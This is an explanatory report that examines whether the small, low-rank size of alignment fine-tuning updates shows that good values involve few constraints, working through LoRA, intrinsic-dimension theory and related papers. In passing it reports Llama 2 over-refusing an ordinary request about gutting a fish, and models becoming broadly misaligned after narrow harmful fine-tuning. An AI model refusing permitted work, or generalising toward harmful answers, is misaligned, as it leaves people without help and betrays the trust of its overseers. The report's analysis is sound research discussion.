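# Whether small fine-tuning updates show that aligned values need few independent constraints

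## The argument from small updates to few value constraints

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its output depends on its weights, which the US telecommunications agency NTIA defines as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine how it responds to inputs. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a fine-tuning guide from the AI company Thinking Machines.

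Developers set a model's parameters in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over text, tens of trillions of word fragments for the leading models, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably behave like a helpful or careful assistant. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further using a much smaller and more selective dataset, such as harmful requests each followed by a refusal. The fine-tuning update is the difference between the parameters before and after this stage. Researchers have found that this update can be surprisingly simple, and some people take its simplicity as a clue to how complicated good values are.

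"Simple" here usually means low rank. Most of a model's parameters are entries in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step the model multiplies its activations, a list of numbers representing its current state, by a matrix to get a new list. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, meaning the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. A matrix of this size can have any rank up to 4,096.

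A rank-one matrix is the product of one column, b, and one row, a. If W is the original matrix and x the incoming list of activations, adding a rank-one update gives

(W + ba)x = Wx + b(ax).

The term ax is a single number that measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input. The update moves the output along one direction, b, in proportion to that number. Specifying the update takes 8,192 numbers, 4,096 for the column b and 4,096 for the row a, which is 1/2,048 of the number of entries in the full matrix.

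Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, turned this into a training method. In low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes the pretrained matrix and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update. The developer picks the rank r in advance, and the adapter has r × (inputs + outputs) trainable numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice even though the full rank was 12,288. With adapters of rank four, the stored copy of the fine-tuned part shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Only the update is low-rank, and *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) notes that the sum of the pretrained matrix and a low-rank adapter may still have full rank.

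Small updates can also be enough when the aim of fine-tuning is safety. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-one adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and mostly preserved their performance in mathematics, science and coding, which full fine-tuning damaged. When they varied the rank on the largest model, rank one gave the best or nearly the best trade-off. They concluded that the safety alignment task is "inherently low-rank".

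### The worry and the argument against it

A result about matrices bears on values because of an older worry about the goals of powerful AI systems. A future that people would call good seems to need many things at once, including life, health, freedom, company and access to the truth, and nobody has managed to list them all. If a system pursues a goal that covers most of these things but leaves one out, nothing in the goal protects the missing one, and a capable enough system may sacrifice it for a little more of everything else. The worry combines a claim that value is complicated (the list is long) with a claim that it is fragile (missing an item can cost most of what mattered). *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an AI whose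 notion of goodness might put too much weight on respecting social consensus and too little on discovering uncomfortable truths. The more such conditions an aligned goal has to meet, the harder it is to give a system that goal.

The argument from small updates tries to show that they are few. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Alignment fine-tuning changes only a few directions in a model's parameters.
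2. The number of directions it needs equals the number of independent things it has to get right.
3. What it gets right is what an aligned goal needs.
4. So an aligned goal has to satisfy only a few independent constraints.

A constraint is a condition that a model, a goal or an outcome must meet to count as acceptable. Constraints are independent when meeting some of them does not ensure that the others are met, which depends on the space of possibilities being considered. Refusing to help with a bomb and refusing to help with a poison are separate conditions in the space of all possible programs, since many programs would do one but not the other. But the models within reach of a small adjustment to one pretrained model may nearly always do both or neither. The claim that alignment has "few independent constraints" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the space.

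The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the first three steps. Measuring the rank and size of alignment updates will test premise 1, which already needs careful wording. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned all the parameters of their 14-billion-parameter model, the change in most layers had a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100. (Stable rank estimates how many directions account for most of a change, and gives little weight to directions in which the change is slight.) When they restricted the rank, training worked with one direction per matrix. The premise is therefore defensible only as a claim that low-rank updates can be enough, not that unrestricted fine-tuning produces them. Even in their leaner set-ups, where adapting 16 middle layers was often enough, the total was at least 16 separate rank-one updates.

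The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Its appeal comes from school algebra, where ten independent linear equations generally need ten adjustable unknowns, so someone who solves a system by adjusting one unknown can infer that it had only one independent condition. Whether the same inference holds for a neural network depends first on geometry, which is discussed next. It also depends on how much the pretrained model already supplied, how one update can change many behaviours together, and what a single direction for refusal or goodness represents. The report examines premise 3 last, looking at the gap between good behaviour on test prompts and good outcomes in the world.

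A result from Hu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt premise 2 in its bare form. One of the tasks they fine-tuned GPT-3 on was turning English questions into queries in SQL, a database language. A correct query has to name the right columns, set the right conditions and follow SQL's grammar, and an error in any of these spoils it. A very low-rank update was enough, even though a correct query has more than one or two independent requirements. The natural explanation is that GPT-3 already had most of the ability the task required, and a defender of premise 2 has to explain why values are different.

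### How people have made the argument

Technical papers mostly assert premise 1 alone. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) states that alignment "appears to reside in a small subspace of the parameter space". The paper examines how fine-tuning on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, breaks a model's safety training, and the few directions it describes are those along which changing the parameters degrades safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman wanted to add refusals without harming reasoning. Premise 1 is enough for both purposes, and neither requires a view about how many things human values contain.

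The step from small updates to values appears in more informal writing. In *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, published in January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI alignment takes place, Gunnar_Zarncke argues that human values are learnable only because evolution channelled motivation through a small number of narrow pathways. As a result, a few quantities drive behaviour even where people's stated values seem to vary endlessly. The inconsistency of human values, which many writers treat as an obstacle, would then be a hopeful sign of this compression.

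To show how much this matters, Gunnar_Zarncke borrowed a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the situation. For a driver these might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. They proved that a learner can, with probability at least 1 − δ, come within ε of the expert's performance if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

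m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where γ sets how far ahead rewards count. Gunnar_Zarncke put in ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and, for a horizon of about a hundred steps, γ = 0.99. Ten value dimensions then call for about 120 million demonstrations, and a thousand dimensions for about 21 billion. The ratio is about 177, which the post rounds to 200. If learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, the post concludes, "we are doomed".

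The numbers cannot support so strong a conclusion, and the author professed confidence only in the direction of the argument. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that a learner needs them, so "at least 20 billion" treats an upper bound as a lower bound. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a ten per cent tolerance, but in the theorem ε is an absolute gap in a total reward that can reach 100 when γ is 0.99, which makes the tolerance much stricter. If one allows a gap of ten per cent of that maximum, the same formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations for a thousand dimensions and 12,000 for ten. The ratio between the two counts stays about the same, but the counts are no longer large enough to justify the post's pessimism.

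The meaning of k matters more for the argument about constraints, because k counts features that Abbeel and Ng's learner is given in advance. The learner has to work out only how the expert trades them off. Ten dimensions of value, in this sense, are ten weights on ten things the learner can already recognise. If one of the ten is "nobody suffers needlessly", the formula leaves out the information needed to recognise suffering.

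Gunnar_Zarncke's post cites some evidence from language models. One study broke preference judgments into 2,048 components and found that most of the useful ones among the top hundred came before the fortieth. Another found that four components of a model's internal activity, which accounted for about 15 per cent of the variance, reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference training. The post suggests that such low dimensionality could explain why Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback guided by written principles, works better than expected. It also proposes testing whether predictions of a person's answers to value questions stop improving much after about 150 pairwise comparisons, as they should if values have about ten dimensions. Because this test would measure people, it would be a better guide to the dimensionality of human values than the rank of an adapter.

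A comment under the post adds the missing connection to small updates. The commenter cites work on emergent misalignment as "another line of evidence". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes this phenomenon as a model giving stereotypically evil answers in unrelated settings after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Often one direction or a few directions in the model's activations control the change. The commenter infers that "an extremely small subspace is behind a model's understanding of morality" and, with a "(presumably?)", behind the structure of morality in the training data. This inference combines premises 1 to 4, but concerns activations rather than parameters. The commenter also hopes that, if badness generalises this readily, training a model to be good in many respects might produce an "emergent alignment" that spreads as well.

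Another commenter objected that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, which does not make elephants simple to describe to someone who has never heard of one. The first commenter conceded having been "a bit glib" and offered a different conjecture instead, that if one ranked possible actions by how good people judge them to be and looked for the main patterns in the rankings, fewer than ten patterns would account for most of the variation. This may be true, but it is a guess about human judgments, and a small update to a language model is at best indirect evidence for it. Accounting for most of the variation would also not be enough to resolve the worry, because a rare situation can contribute almost nothing to the variation and still be the one in which a powerful system does the damage.

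Some optimists don't need premise 2. beren, another LessWrong user, has argued that fine-tuning need not specify human values from scratch, because the pretrained model already represents them well and they "merely have to be given primacy". On this view, a small update can be enough however complicated values are, since it only has to select what is already there. This argument is better than the one from few constraints, but people easily confuse them because both start from the same experiments. The *If Anyone Builds It* page grants that correlated good behaviours are a positive sign, "albeit a minor one", but doubts that a model's "goodness" direction matches real goodness, or that having the concept means acting on it.

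### What one can count when a model learns to refuse

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "dimension" to mean different things. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training is a useful example for separating these meanings, because we can estimate the number of dimensions, at least roughly, under several of them.

A rank-one adapter has one direction per matrix and, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 8,192 adjustable numbers. Either count is a fair measure of how small the update is, and the total grows with the number of matrices the developer adapts.

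Behaviours are what the model does in response to particular inputs. The main safety test, StrongREJECT, has 310 harmful queries, and a second, BeaverTails, covers 14 categories of harm. One could say that training has to get 310 things right, or 14, or just one, which is to refuse whatever is harmful. All three descriptions fit the same model, so the number of behaviours depends on how finely one divides them.

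A model may represent a concept, such as harmfulness or refusal, along one direction of its activations. One such direction can serve all 310 queries, but only because the rest of the network can recognise that an innocent-looking chemistry question is about a weapon. The count does not include that ability.

Refusals matter for their effects in the world, such as whether the person who asked goes on to hurt somebody, and whether a worried parent can find out which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A safety test made up of harmful queries can't measure the second effect. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on it, though it would fail the reasoning benchmarks that Xue and Mirzasoleiman also ran. Over-refusal is a real failure. The *If Anyone Builds It* page quotes an exchange in which Llama 2, an earlier model from Meta, declined to explain how to gut a fish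 because this was not ethical. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, as a problem that calls for other defences, although a person with bad intentions would use them.

Bits measure something different, the amount of information needed to specify a thing. At 16 bits per number, the 8,192 numbers of the rank-one adapter take 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. The instruction "refuse harmful requests" has 23 characters and fits into 184 bits, but only for a reader who already knows English and has a good idea of what harms people. Similarly, the size of a fine-tuning update depends on what the pretrained model already contains. It also depends on how much there was to learn. Thinking Machines explain the appeal of low-rank adapters by the mismatch between a terabit of weights and the gigabit or megabit of training data that an update has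 to represent. A few thousand examples of refusal may need only a small update because they contain little that is new to the model, however many things a good future requires.

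## When the number of trainable directions counts constraints

Premise 2 relies on the school-algebra idea that ten independent equations need ten adjustable unknowns. A version of this idea holds for neural networks, provided the trainable directions are random. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced this version with a problem that can be solved by hand, then applied the same procedure to real networks. The findings later helped to motivate low-rank adapters, so the argument from small updates can be traced partly to respectable research.

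### Ten sums and a thousand parameters

Suppose 1,000 parameters are divided into ten groups of 100. The parameters in the first group have to add up to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Training starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which here is the total squared error in the ten sums.

Many settings of the parameters solve the problem. From any solution, one can raise one parameter and lower another in the same group by the same amount, and every sum stays right. Each group allows 99 independent adjustments of this sort, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions inside a space with 1,000. The ten missing dimensions are the codimension of the solution set, which is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the set. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension of a problem, d_int, as this codimension, so that

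D = d_int + s,

where D is the number of parameters and s is the dimension of the solution set. They describe the intrinsic dimension as "the number of things one needs to get right". For the ten sums this is exactly true, because each required sum removes one dimension from the solution set.

Nobody can calculate the solution set of a large neural network, so Li and colleagues estimated its codimension by experiment. They trained networks under the rule

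θ = θ₀ + Pz.

The list θ₀ holds the D starting parameters, and P is a table of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Each column is a random direction in parameter space. Training adjusts only the d numbers in z, so the parameters can change only within a d-dimensional slice of parameter space, or subspace, that passes through the starting point. The experimenter increases d until training succeeds.

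With the ten sums it is easy to see why success should come when d reaches the codimension. Let M be the matrix that computes the ten sums from the parameters, and let c be the list of required values from 1 to 10. A solution has to satisfy Mθ = c, and substituting the training rule gives

(MP)z = c − Mθ₀.

The right-hand side lists the ten corrections that the starting sums need. On the left, z has d entries, so the product can reach only a d-dimensional part of the ten-dimensional space of possible corrections. If d is nine, the reachable part is a random nine-dimensional slice, which has zero probability of containing the required list of corrections. Similarly, a line drawn at a random angle through one point on a page has no chance of passing exactly through a second point. If d is ten, the reachable part is almost surely the whole space, so a solution exists. When Li and colleagues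 ran the experiment, solutions first appeared at ten directions.

This count includes constraints that the starting point already meets. Suppose nine of the ten sums are already right and the tenth is wrong. A random change that fixes the tenth will disturb the other nine, so nine random directions still almost surely fail. Success in a small random subspace is therefore evidence for optimism about alignment, because if the task had many independent constraints, random changes would have broken some that were already met.

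Real tasks rarely have exact solutions, so Li and colleagues usually counted a network as successful if it reached 90 per cent of the performance of the best network they had trained in the ordinary way. They found large differences between tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Random directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 562 | 4 |
| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 |
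| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 199,210 | 750 |
| Playing the video game Pong from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Memorising random labels for 50,000 digits | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1,248,424 | more than 500,000 |

These numbers depended little on network size. Across twenty networks that learned to recognise digits, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, while the number of directions varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra parameter just added a dimension to the solution set.

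The random-label result is the most relevant to premise 2. The same large network needed about 750 directions to learn the true labels of the digits and 190,000 to learn random ones, although both training sets had 50,000 labels. A network that learns what most sevens look like will also get the remaining sevens right, but it has to memorise random labels one by one. So the procedure is sensitive to how many things a given network has to learn independently, which is much closer to what the optimist wants to know than the number of correct answers. The number of directions doesn't equal the number of things learned, since the random labels took 3.8 directions each. Li and colleagues also scored the true labels on unseen images but the random ones on the training images, because nobody can predict a random label.

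### How the starting point and the standard change the count

Codimension in the strict sense stops being useful once every network with a loss below some threshold counts as a solution. A small change to such a network in any direction usually gives another solution. The solution set therefore has as many dimensions as the whole space, and its codimension is zero even though random lines still miss it. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, replaced codimension with a measure of how large the solution set looks from the starting point.

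They began with an experimental definition. For a chosen loss ε, let S be the set of parameter settings with a loss of ε or less. The threshold training dimension, d*, is the smallest number of random directions for which training reaches S with high probability. In their main experiments, "high probability" meant nine runs out of ten. They measured d* for three small image-recognition networks on five datasets. In each case, the success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one as they added directions.

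To explain the jump, imagine a sphere of radius one around the starting point, and draw a straight line from that point to every solution. The places where the lines cross the sphere form a kind of shadow of S. A subspace through the starting point reaches S only if it also meets this shadow, so the question becomes how big a shadow has to be before a random subspace will hit it. The relevant measure of size is the Gaussian width,

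w(S) = ½ E[max g·(x − y)],

where x and y range over the points of the set and g is a list of D independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. The formula amounts to measuring how far the set extends in a random direction, averaging over directions, and scaling the result. The square of the width behaves like a dimension. A ball of radius one in n dimensions, for example, has a squared width of about n, even if it sits inside a much larger space.

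Gordon's escape theorem, which the mathematician Yehoram Gordon proved in 1988, connects this width to random subspaces. If k = D − d is larger than w(S)², where S now stands for the shadow, then a random d-dimensional subspace misses it with a probability of at least

1 − 3.5 exp(−(k/√(k + 1) − w(S))² / 18),

which soon comes close to one as k grows. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the threshold lies at

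d* = D − w(S)².

This is the same equation as for the ten sums, except that the squared width replaces the dimension of the solution set. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold as the "effective codimension" of the solutions as seen from the starting point.

Gordon's theorem covers only misses. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen and colleagues, 2013) proved the matching result for hits, but only for convex shapes, which contain the straight path between any two of their points. The low-loss regions of neural networks are generally not convex, so a random subspace above the threshold could still miss. This gap doesn't affect premise 2, because the optimist's inference from success in few directions to few constraints needs only the theorem about misses. If the effective codimension had been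 much larger than d, the subspace would almost certainly have missed. Failure is harder to interpret because a subspace may contain solutions that the training algorithm doesn't find. Cheng and colleagues found that one common algorithm needed 1.6 to 2 times as many directions as another to train the same small network to the same standard.

The threshold falls when training starts closer to a solution. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking in a random direction in the night sky, where you are more likely to see the moon if you are closer to it. They tested the idea by training each network normally for 4, 8 or 16 steps before confining it to a random subspace. For high target accuracies, networks that had more steps of normal training then needed fewer random directions. A stricter standard raises the threshold because fewer settings of the weights meet it.

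When a problem has k equally weighted constraints, Cheng and colleagues show that training in d random directions leaves, on average, a share 1 − d/k of the squared error. For the ten sums, if all the parameters start at zero, the squared error is 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385. Reducing it to 38.5 takes nine random directions on average, and reducing it to 192.5 takes five. If training starts from a better point, with an error of 77, five directions are enough to reach 38.5. There are ten constraints in every case, so a count of five could mean five constraints, a loose standard or a good starting point.

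On real tasks, the measured intrinsic dimension can depend heavily on the performance standard. When Li and colleagues required a full match to a well-tuned network, the intrinsic dimension could be nearly as high as D, the total number of parameters. It could also drop sharply when confinement to a subspace slightly improved performance. They settled on 90 per cent of the network's performance partly because the results were more stable. Cheng and colleagues give a geometric reason why exact matching can require so many directions. If the acceptable solutions form a small ball of radius ρ at a distance R from the start, the number needed is roughly D(1 − ρ²/R²). When ρ is one-tenth of R, a random subspace needs about 99 per cent of all directions. Small random subspaces therefore work only when the solution set is wide in nearly every direction.

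Cheng and colleagues also ran into the problem in their own experiments. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11.2 million parameters, in random subspaces. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 6,000 directions to reach the target loss, which they had set by training the full network. When they retrained the full network under conditions closer to those of the subspace runs, it reached a much lower loss, and none of the subspace sizes they had originally tried could meet this new target.

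A 90 per cent standard is a problem for values because the errors could all fall in one place. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST images, so a network that recognised nine digits perfectly and never recognised the tenth would score about 90 per cent. Nothing suggests that the networks in the experiment failed in this way, but the standard would have allowed it. The older worry about values is that a system could get most of them right and miss one completely.

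Larsen and colleagues' formula for a simple bowl-shaped loss makes the point more general. It implies that the threshold is at most about

Σ R² / (R² + rᵢ²), with rᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ,

where R is the distance from the start to the best solution, ε is the tolerated loss and λᵢ measures how steeply the loss rises along direction i. Each direction adds between zero and one to the total, so the formula works as a soft count of constraints. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, a direction with λ = 2 adds 0.99, which is almost a full constraint. A direction that the loss penalises a thousand times less, with λ = 0.002, adds only 0.09. A requirement that rarely affects the training loss can therefore almost vanish from the count, even if people would regard a violation as a disaster.

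The threshold also depends on the direction from the starting point to the solution. In synthetic problems, Cheng and colleagues changed only this direction, keeping the shape of the loss, the distance to the solution and the tolerance the same, and the threshold changed by a factor of up to 37. Errors along steep directions raise the loss more, so a random subspace has to correct them more precisely. The threshold therefore depends on the starting point as well as the task, and it can differ greatly between starting points even when the set of acceptable models is the same.

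### Directions that training chooses

All of this depends on choosing the subspace at random, without regard to where the solutions are. In the example of the ten sums, suppose every parameter starts at zero. Let v be the direction in which each parameter of the first group has the value 0.01, each parameter of the second 0.02, and so on up to 0.10 for the tenth. If we train a single number z under the rule θ = zv, then at z = 1 the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth, so one trainable number satisfies ten independent constraints.

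This doesn't contradict the theorem, because v is not a random direction. Whoever chose v already knew the ten required sums and built them into it, so z only sets how far to move. For any problem that has a solution, the difference between the solution and the starting point gives such a direction, and a straight line along it reaches the solution however many constraints there are. Li and colleagues make a related remark about ordinary training, which could often follow a straight line downhill if somebody knew the right direction in advance. Every fine-tuning update, considered as one long list of parameter changes, therefore lies along a single direction. This is true whether the update teaches a model one fact or a whole language, so it can't be evidence that either has few constraints.

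A well-chosen subspace can reach full accuracy with fewer trainable directions than a random one. Larsen and colleagues first trained networks in the full parameter space and extracted the main directions of the path the parameters took. They then returned the networks to their starting parameters and retrained them using only those directions. In networks with roughly 20,000 to 270,000 parameters, between 20 and 60 directions were enough for full accuracy. Random subspaces of the same size did much worse.

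Similarly, Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early language model, on eight language-understanding tasks, training each internal layer along only 32 directions, or 64 for the largest task. When they took the directions from the path of an earlier fine-tuning run on the same task, the model scored 84.4 on average, close to the 85.4 it reached with full fine-tuning. With the same number of random directions, it scored 71.1. Training only the input and output layers gave 57.0. So 32 directions per layer came close to full performance only because an earlier run had already been used to find them.

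The directions that Zhang and colleagues chose for one task generally worked better on another task than random directions did, which suggests that the tasks share some structure. But the number 32 is not an estimate of how many things the model had to get right, because it leaves out the information used to choose the directions, which came from a complete fine-tuning run.

### What the rank of an update counts

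Low-rank adapters are different because training chooses both the column b and the row a of a rank-one update, and therefore its direction. Even with b fixed, a single rank-one update can satisfy thousands of independent constraints.

Recall that a rank-one update ba changes the output for an input x by b(ax). Take 4,096 lists of activations, x₁ to x₄₀₉₆, that are linearly independent, meaning that one can't build any of them from the others by scaling and adding. For each xᵢ, choose any number cᵢ as the amount by which the output should move along b. The row a then has to satisfy 4,096 equations:

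ax₁ = c₁, ax₂ = c₂, …, ax₄₀₉₆ = c₄₀₉₆.

The row a has 4,096 entries, one unknown for each equation. If the activations form the columns of a square matrix X and the chosen amounts form a row c, the solution is a = cX⁻¹. This solution exists for every choice of amounts, so changing one amount doesn't restrict the others. The constraints are therefore independent, and a rank-one update meets all 4,096 of them.

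A rank-one update can't move outputs along different directions, because every change it makes is a multiple of b. If x₁ needs a correction along one direction and x₂ needs one along another, the update must have rank at least two. More generally, suppose the columns of a matrix C are the desired corrections for each input. The only update that produces all of them is CX⁻¹, whose rank equals the rank of C. The required rank is therefore the number of independent output directions among the corrections, regardless of how many inputs need correcting or how intricate the pattern of corrections is.

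If some activations are nearly combinations of others, the vector a may need very large entries, which would disturb the outputs for other inputs. Ordinary training might also never find such a solution. But the construction still shows that a low rank does not imply few constraints. For example, if the 310 queries in the StrongREJECT test produce independent lists of activations at one layer, a single rank-one update could in principle set the strength of refusal separately for each query, as a lookup table would. A low rank is therefore compatible with either one general rule about harm or 310 unrelated decisions. Distinguishing between them requires testing the model on queries that were not in its training data.

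A rank-one update can also fail when there are very few constraints. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) gives an example with a two-by-two update whose top row is w, x and whose bottom row is y, z. The task requires w = 1, z = 4 and x + y = 0. A two-by-two matrix has rank one only if wz = xy, so xy would have to be 4. But y = −x, so xy = −x², which is never positive. A rank-one update therefore cannot meet these three constraints, even though it has three free numbers, while a rank-two update can. Whether a low rank is enough depends on how the constraints combine as well as on how many there are.

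Jang and colleagues also proved a general limit. They assumed that the model's outputs change roughly in proportion to the update, which earlier experiments had found to be true of many language fine-tuning tasks, though not all. If a best solution exists for N training examples with K outputs each, then one exists with a rank r that satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

For 1,000 examples with one output each, this guarantees a solution of rank 44 or less, even if the examples have nothing in common. The rank needed grows no faster than the square root of the number of conditions. So a rank of 44 would be unsurprising for a thousand separate requirements, and a smaller rank would be possible if the corrections happened to point in similar directions.

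Counting an update's adjustable values instead of its rank would not save premise 2, because the total is far too large to show that an aligned goal needs only a few constraints. A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is the product of a column and a row with 8,192 entries between them. It has 8,191 free numbers, one fewer than that, because doubling the column and halving the row leaves the update unchanged. Sixteen such updates, one for each of the 16 middle layers that were often enough in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, would have 131,056. If adapters had no special relationship to the solutions, this total would limit the number of independent equations they could meet. Even that limit is doubtful, because low-rank matrices have the form of a network's own operations, in which a pattern in the input produces a change in the output. They may therefore fit a network's solutions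 much better than the same number of random directions would.

Papers that report an "intrinsic dimension" do not always measure it with random directions. To compare ways of writing out a solution to a reasoning problem, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures how large a low-rank adapter a model needs to reach a given performance. The paper uses adapters because random projections are hard to train and perform less well in larger models. Its numbers may be a sound way to compare styles of reasoning, but they are not codimensions and do not count the things a model has to get right.

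### Which results bear on the number of constraints

Premise 2 therefore holds only for experiments that fix random directions before training and find that a small number of them is enough. A finished update can have low rank, a low-rank adapter can succeed, and a model's behaviour can change along a single direction even when there are many independent constraints. Most of the evidence that people cite for the simplicity of alignment, including Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-one refusal training, is of these three kinds.

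Researchers have also run random-subspace experiments on language models, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier measurements of hundreds to thousands of directions for ordinary language tasks. These measurements limit how many constraints there can be, but only for changes to a particular pretrained model. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region of good solutions, where random changes are unusually likely to help. The same task could need many more directions from a random starting point, even though the finished model would have to meet the same requirements.

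The limit also applies only to the task used in the experiment. Cheng and colleagues trained nearly identical networks on two collections of small photographs, one with ten categories and one with a hundred. Training on the second took five to nine times as many random directions. A low count for refusing harmful requests is likewise little evidence about how many directions honesty, respect for people's choices or restraint in the use of power would need, unless training for refusal also produces them.

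If someone repeated the refusal experiment with random directions and found that 500 were enough, that would be good evidence that refusal training imposes at most about 500 effective constraints near that pretrained model, at the error rate the test allows. For evidence about aligned goals, the experimenters would need a loss that penalised every kind of failure that matters, and a standard strict enough that a model couldn't pass if training had left any one of them uncorrected. Writing that loss would require much of the knowledge about values that the dispute over complexity is about.

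## How small alignment updates are when measured

Premise 1 is that alignment fine-tuning changes only a few directions in a model's parameters. Researchers have tested claims like this in two ways. Some restrict an update before training to find out how small it can be and still work. Others let training change every parameter, then measure how many directions the finished update uses. A low number from the first kind of experiment doesn't imply a low number from the second, because unrestricted training may use more directions than it needs.

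### The smallest updates that work

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied Li and colleagues' random-direction procedure to pretrained language models, including RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters. With 207 trainable numbers, RoBERTa-Large reached 90 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On a similar task with pairs of questions, it needed 774 trainable numbers.

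Both tasks have only two possible answers, so the 90 per cent standard is generous. If full fine-tuning gets 90 per cent of the answers right, the restricted model has to get 81 per cent, while random guessing gets 50. The figure of 207 also depends on training a scaling factor for each layer, which partly determines where the random changes have the most effect. With purely random directions, the first task needed 322. BERT-Base, a smaller and older model, needed 1,608 for the first task and 8,030 for the second, even with the scaling factors.

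Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W according to the rule

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The outer parts of the added term come from the pretrained matrix. One can break any matrix into singular directions, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output direction and has a strength, called its singular value. TinyLoRA takes the strongest few, two in the main experiments, and freezes them. V holds the two input patterns, U the two output directions and Σ the two strengths. The remaining middle part is a two-by-two table that sets how strongly each input pattern feeds each output direction.

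An earlier method trained the four entries of this table. TinyLoRA instead fixes a few random two-by-two tables, P₁ to Pᵤ, and trains only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each table to add. Matrices in different parts of the model can share these numbers, so TinyLoRA can train as few as one number for the whole model.

Morris and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. With 13 trained numbers, the model solved 91 per cent of the test problems, and with 120 it solved 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates solutions from a dataset, reached 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120.

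The paper gives two figures for the model before training, so it is less clear how much the 13 numbers added. The text compares the results above with a baseline of 76 per cent, which makes the gain 15 points. However, a table gives the same model 88.2 per cent before training and lists 76.0 per cent for a smaller model with three billion parameters. If 88.2 is right, the gain was about three points and supervised training made the model worse. The harder tests in that table are better evidence. Across six mathematics tests, the model's average score was 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and 55.2 when training could change every parameter, so the 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain.

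The TinyLoRA measurement is very strong evidence for the optimistic view. Morris and colleagues fixed TinyLoRA's directions before training, without looking at any mathematics problems, whereas ordinary low-rank adapters learn their directions during training. TinyLoRA's subspace isn't random in the sense that Gordon's theorem requires, because it follows the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, but the experiment is close to the kind that premise 2 needs.

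However, this result concerns school mathematics, where a program can check the answers, rather than values. Morris and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend even to science or creative writing. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. The result also depended on the model. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and reached about 85 per cent on GSM8K with 500.

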